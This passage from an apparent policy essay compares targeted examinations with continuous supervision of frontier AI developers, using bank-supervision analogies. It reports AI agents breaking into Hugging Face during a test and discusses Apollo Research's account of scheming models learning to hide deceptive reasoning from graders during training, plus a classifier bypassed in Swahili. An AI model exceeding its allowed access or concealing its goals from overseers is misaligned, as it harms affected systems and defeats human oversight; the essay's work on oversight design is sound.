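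AI regulators could run their own trial. With five developers and ten controls at each, a regulator could randomly choose 25 of the 50 controls for examination, then have a separate team test all 50 a year later. If the unexamined controls got worse, that would be evidence of misplaced effort. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the deficiency rate from 20% to 10%, the regulator would need about 200 controls in each group, or eight years of results. For now, the choice between targeted examinations and continuous supervision has to depend mainly on reasoning about how AI controls fail.

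### The case for continuous supervision

In continuous supervision, a regulator receives information from a company all year and can ask for more at any time. The supervision is "dedicated" if the same team works on one company long enough to know it well. Peter Wills argues in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025) that supervisors should have wide access to information and the power to delay or reverse a model's release. The team can be based at the company or elsewhere. American nuclear inspectors have offices at power plants, but British bank supervisors do most of their work from their own offices.

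One reason to want such a team is that a bank can weaken quickly, and an AI developer can change a classifier's settings in minutes. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the damage happened while a test was running, so an annual examination could only have explained it afterwards. A supervisor might have caught the attack in progress, but only with live alerts and the authority to stop the test. An on-site supervisor who relied on weekly reports would also have learned of the attack too late to stop it.

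Complexity is another reason for continuous supervision. An examiner who arrives for three weeks must first learn which systems exist and who runs them. A dedicated team would already know this, and might notice that an engineer who used to approve exemptions has left and nobody has replaced her. Repeated contact also gives both sides a reason to cooperate, since a developer that hides something now will face more intrusive questions later.

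Unpredictable questions are also harder to prepare for. If examiners always send the same kinds of harmful request, engineers can tune the classifier to block those and little else. It is harder to prepare this narrowly for a supervisor who can ask for any document or attend any meeting. But employees can still talk privately in person, and supervisors rely on the company's summaries because there is far more information than they could read themselves.

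Dedicated teams are affordable because there are few frontier developers. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned solely to each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. Similar teams at five AI developers would need 75 to 100 people. Stein and colleagues argue that a public body's inflexible staffing matters less in a concentrated industry, because the number of audits varies less than in an industry with many small firms.

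None of this guarantees that supervisors will use what they learn. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were in regular contact with its managers and still acted too late.

### Risks that appear before release

The timing of outside tests is a separate problem. Outsiders have usually tested a model shortly before its release, assuming that the danger begins when customers can use it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) accepts that these tests can prevent many harms, such as customers using a model for cybercrime, but argues that they aren't enough. Withdrawing a dangerous model from customers doesn't undo its training, and someone could still steal the weights even if the developer stops using the model.

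Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, wrote on X, "A smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already" (quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). The Hugging Face attack supports his point that harm can occur this early.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. It concerns "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend and hides its intentions or abilities. According to Apollo, a scheming model will escape detection in its finished form only if it is good enough at choosing when to misbehave that it does nothing obviously wrong while people are watching, and if its reasoning is too obscure for people to predict how it would act in other situations.

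Both could become true during training even if neither was true at the start. An early version of the model might write openly about deceiving its graders, and further training might stop it from writing about this without removing the goal. Suppose such reasoning appears in 2% of answers halfway through training and in 0.01% at the end. An examiner who read 299 answers would have a 99.8% chance of seeing it at the halfway point but only about a 3% chance at the end.

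Apollo proposes that outsiders examine three kinds of evidence about a training run:

- **Checkpoints**, which are saved copies of the model from different stages of training. Evaluators could test these without seeing the training data.
- **Training data**, including the tasks the model practised and the rewards it received. This could show whether training had actually rewarded deception, which tests of a checkpoint can't establish.
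- **Decisions by the developer**, such as returning to an earlier checkpoint or adding new examples after it saw bad behaviour.

The record of decisions matters because a series of corrections can do harm even if each one is reasonable. If engineers repeatedly respond to alarming reasoning by training the model on nicer-looking reasoning, they may teach it to hide its actual reasoning. An examiner who saw only the final model would see reasoning that looks harmless and not know how it came to look that way.

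The argument depends on whether scheming is much easier to detect during training than afterwards. Apollo considers this likely but is very uncertain, and acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a true schemer emerge outside experiments. It also says scheming might be undetectable at every stage, in which case access to the training run wouldn't help. Apollo plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it would benefit if they became standard. Its case for testing earlier is still persuasive, because the consequences of missing a scheming model could be very serious and checkpoint tests can run alongside training without delaying a release.

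The case for permanent presence is weaker. Apollo Research calls for embedded evaluators with access equivalent to an employee's, but several of its suggestions are narrow. For example, a developer could choose two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently and give evaluators only the training data used between them. That is close to a targeted examination with unusually deep access. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is similarly limited to agreed models, periods and questions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

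Britain's AI Security Institute suggests a middle course of testing at intervals throughout a model's life, whenever the risk may have risen meaningfully. Examiners might return when a model in training exceeds the previous best on general tests, when the developer connects it to a new tool such as web search, or when outsiders release software that makes the model more capable. The last is easy to miss because the developer may not have changed anything.

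### The case for targeted examinations

Targeted examinations need far fewer staff than continuous supervision. At 43 person-weeks each, three examinations a year at each of five developers would take about 15 full-time examiners, compared with 75 to 100 people for dedicated teams. They also take less of the engineers' time. A regulator with 40 people could carry out a few good examinations, but if it attempted continuous supervision instead, it may have too few staff at each developer to detect problems.

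Targeted examinations are also easier to limit by law. A regulator that has to state its purpose, such as checking a classifier, can ask for the classifier's logs but not for every document about the next model. The company can challenge a request that goes beyond that purpose, and a court can check the request against it. Continuous supervisors need much more discretion because they don't know in advance what they will look for. They could use it to favour a company or to make unreasonable demands of one they dislike, and confidentiality would make either hard for outsiders to see.

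Short visits also give examiners less time to grow close to the company's staff. Rotating examiners through a dedicated team can limit that risk, but it also reduces the familiarity that makes the team useful.

A narrow examination also exposes fewer secrets. Apollo Research distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that someone can pass on in a few sentences, such as a new training method. A developer can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own computers and limiting how much leaves them, but these controls don't stop an evaluator from remembering a method. A team that spends a year at a developer will learn many such methods, while one that spends three weeks examining a classifier may learn none.

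These advantages disappear if the regulator examines the wrong control. Three excellent examinations of the classifier wouldn't reveal that a sandbox leaks. A regulator that relies only on targeted examinations therefore needs some other way to decide what to examine.

### How bank supervisors combine the two

Bank supervisors use continuous monitoring to choose the subjects of deeper reviews. The largest American banks send daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on their business and controls, and supervisors spend most of their time reading them. According to Eisenbach and colleagues in *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (2015), a supervisor might also ask a manager, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" If the answer or the numbers look wrong, supervisors can add the subject to their plan and send specialists to test it.

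The deeper review also helps with monitoring. Specialists may discover that a monthly figure omits half of what it should cover, and supervisors can then ask the bank to correct it. Without such checks, supervisors could rely on a misleading figure for years.

The same combination would have worked well for the classifier. An automatic daily comparison of traffic counts with approved exemptions could have revealed the unapproved exemption as soon as it began, rather than in May, when examiners found it. But the comparison would not have revealed the classifier's weakness in Swahili, because Swahili requests did go through the classifier. Someone had to write and send requests in Swahili to find that weakness.

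### Choosing for a particular control

The choice between continuous monitoring and a targeted examination depends largely on what happens if the regulator finds a failure late. If a manager approves a release without reading the test results, examiners can still reconstruct what happened from the records a month later. But discovering the theft of a model's weights a month later won't get them back. Continuous monitoring is more useful when the harm is quick or permanent, when evidence disappears, or when a computer can detect the warning sign. A targeted examination is better when the question is clear, the evidence lasts, and the answer requires scarce experts.

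| Control | Main method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's settings and exemptions | Continuous automated monitoring | They can change in minutes, and software can compare them with the approvals |
| The classifier's resistance to attack | Targeted examination after a change or a new attack | Specialists must look for weaknesses that the logs don't show |
| Access to model weights | Continuous monitoring, with occasional attempts at theft | Theft is permanent, and a single copy is enough |
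| The release gate | Targeted examination after selected releases | Decisions are few and leave dated records |
| The sandbox for dangerous tests | Live monitoring while tests run, with a targeted examination beforehand | Agents can cause harm before anyone reads a report |
| Safeguards against scheming during training | Repeated access to checkpoints and decision records throughout the run | Later training may hide the evidence |

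A developer could do some of the continuous monitoring itself by running the software and alerting the regulator when the settings don't match the approvals. Examiners could occasionally create a harmless mismatch to check that the alert arrives. This would require a reporting duty and some legal access, but not a resident team.

A resident team becomes easier to justify as the number of examinations grows. Fifteen people working 44 weeks a year could complete about 15 examinations as large as the classifier's. A regulator that already needed that many examinations at one developer could assign the same people there permanently at little extra cost. They would, however, have to divide their time between examinations and monitoring.
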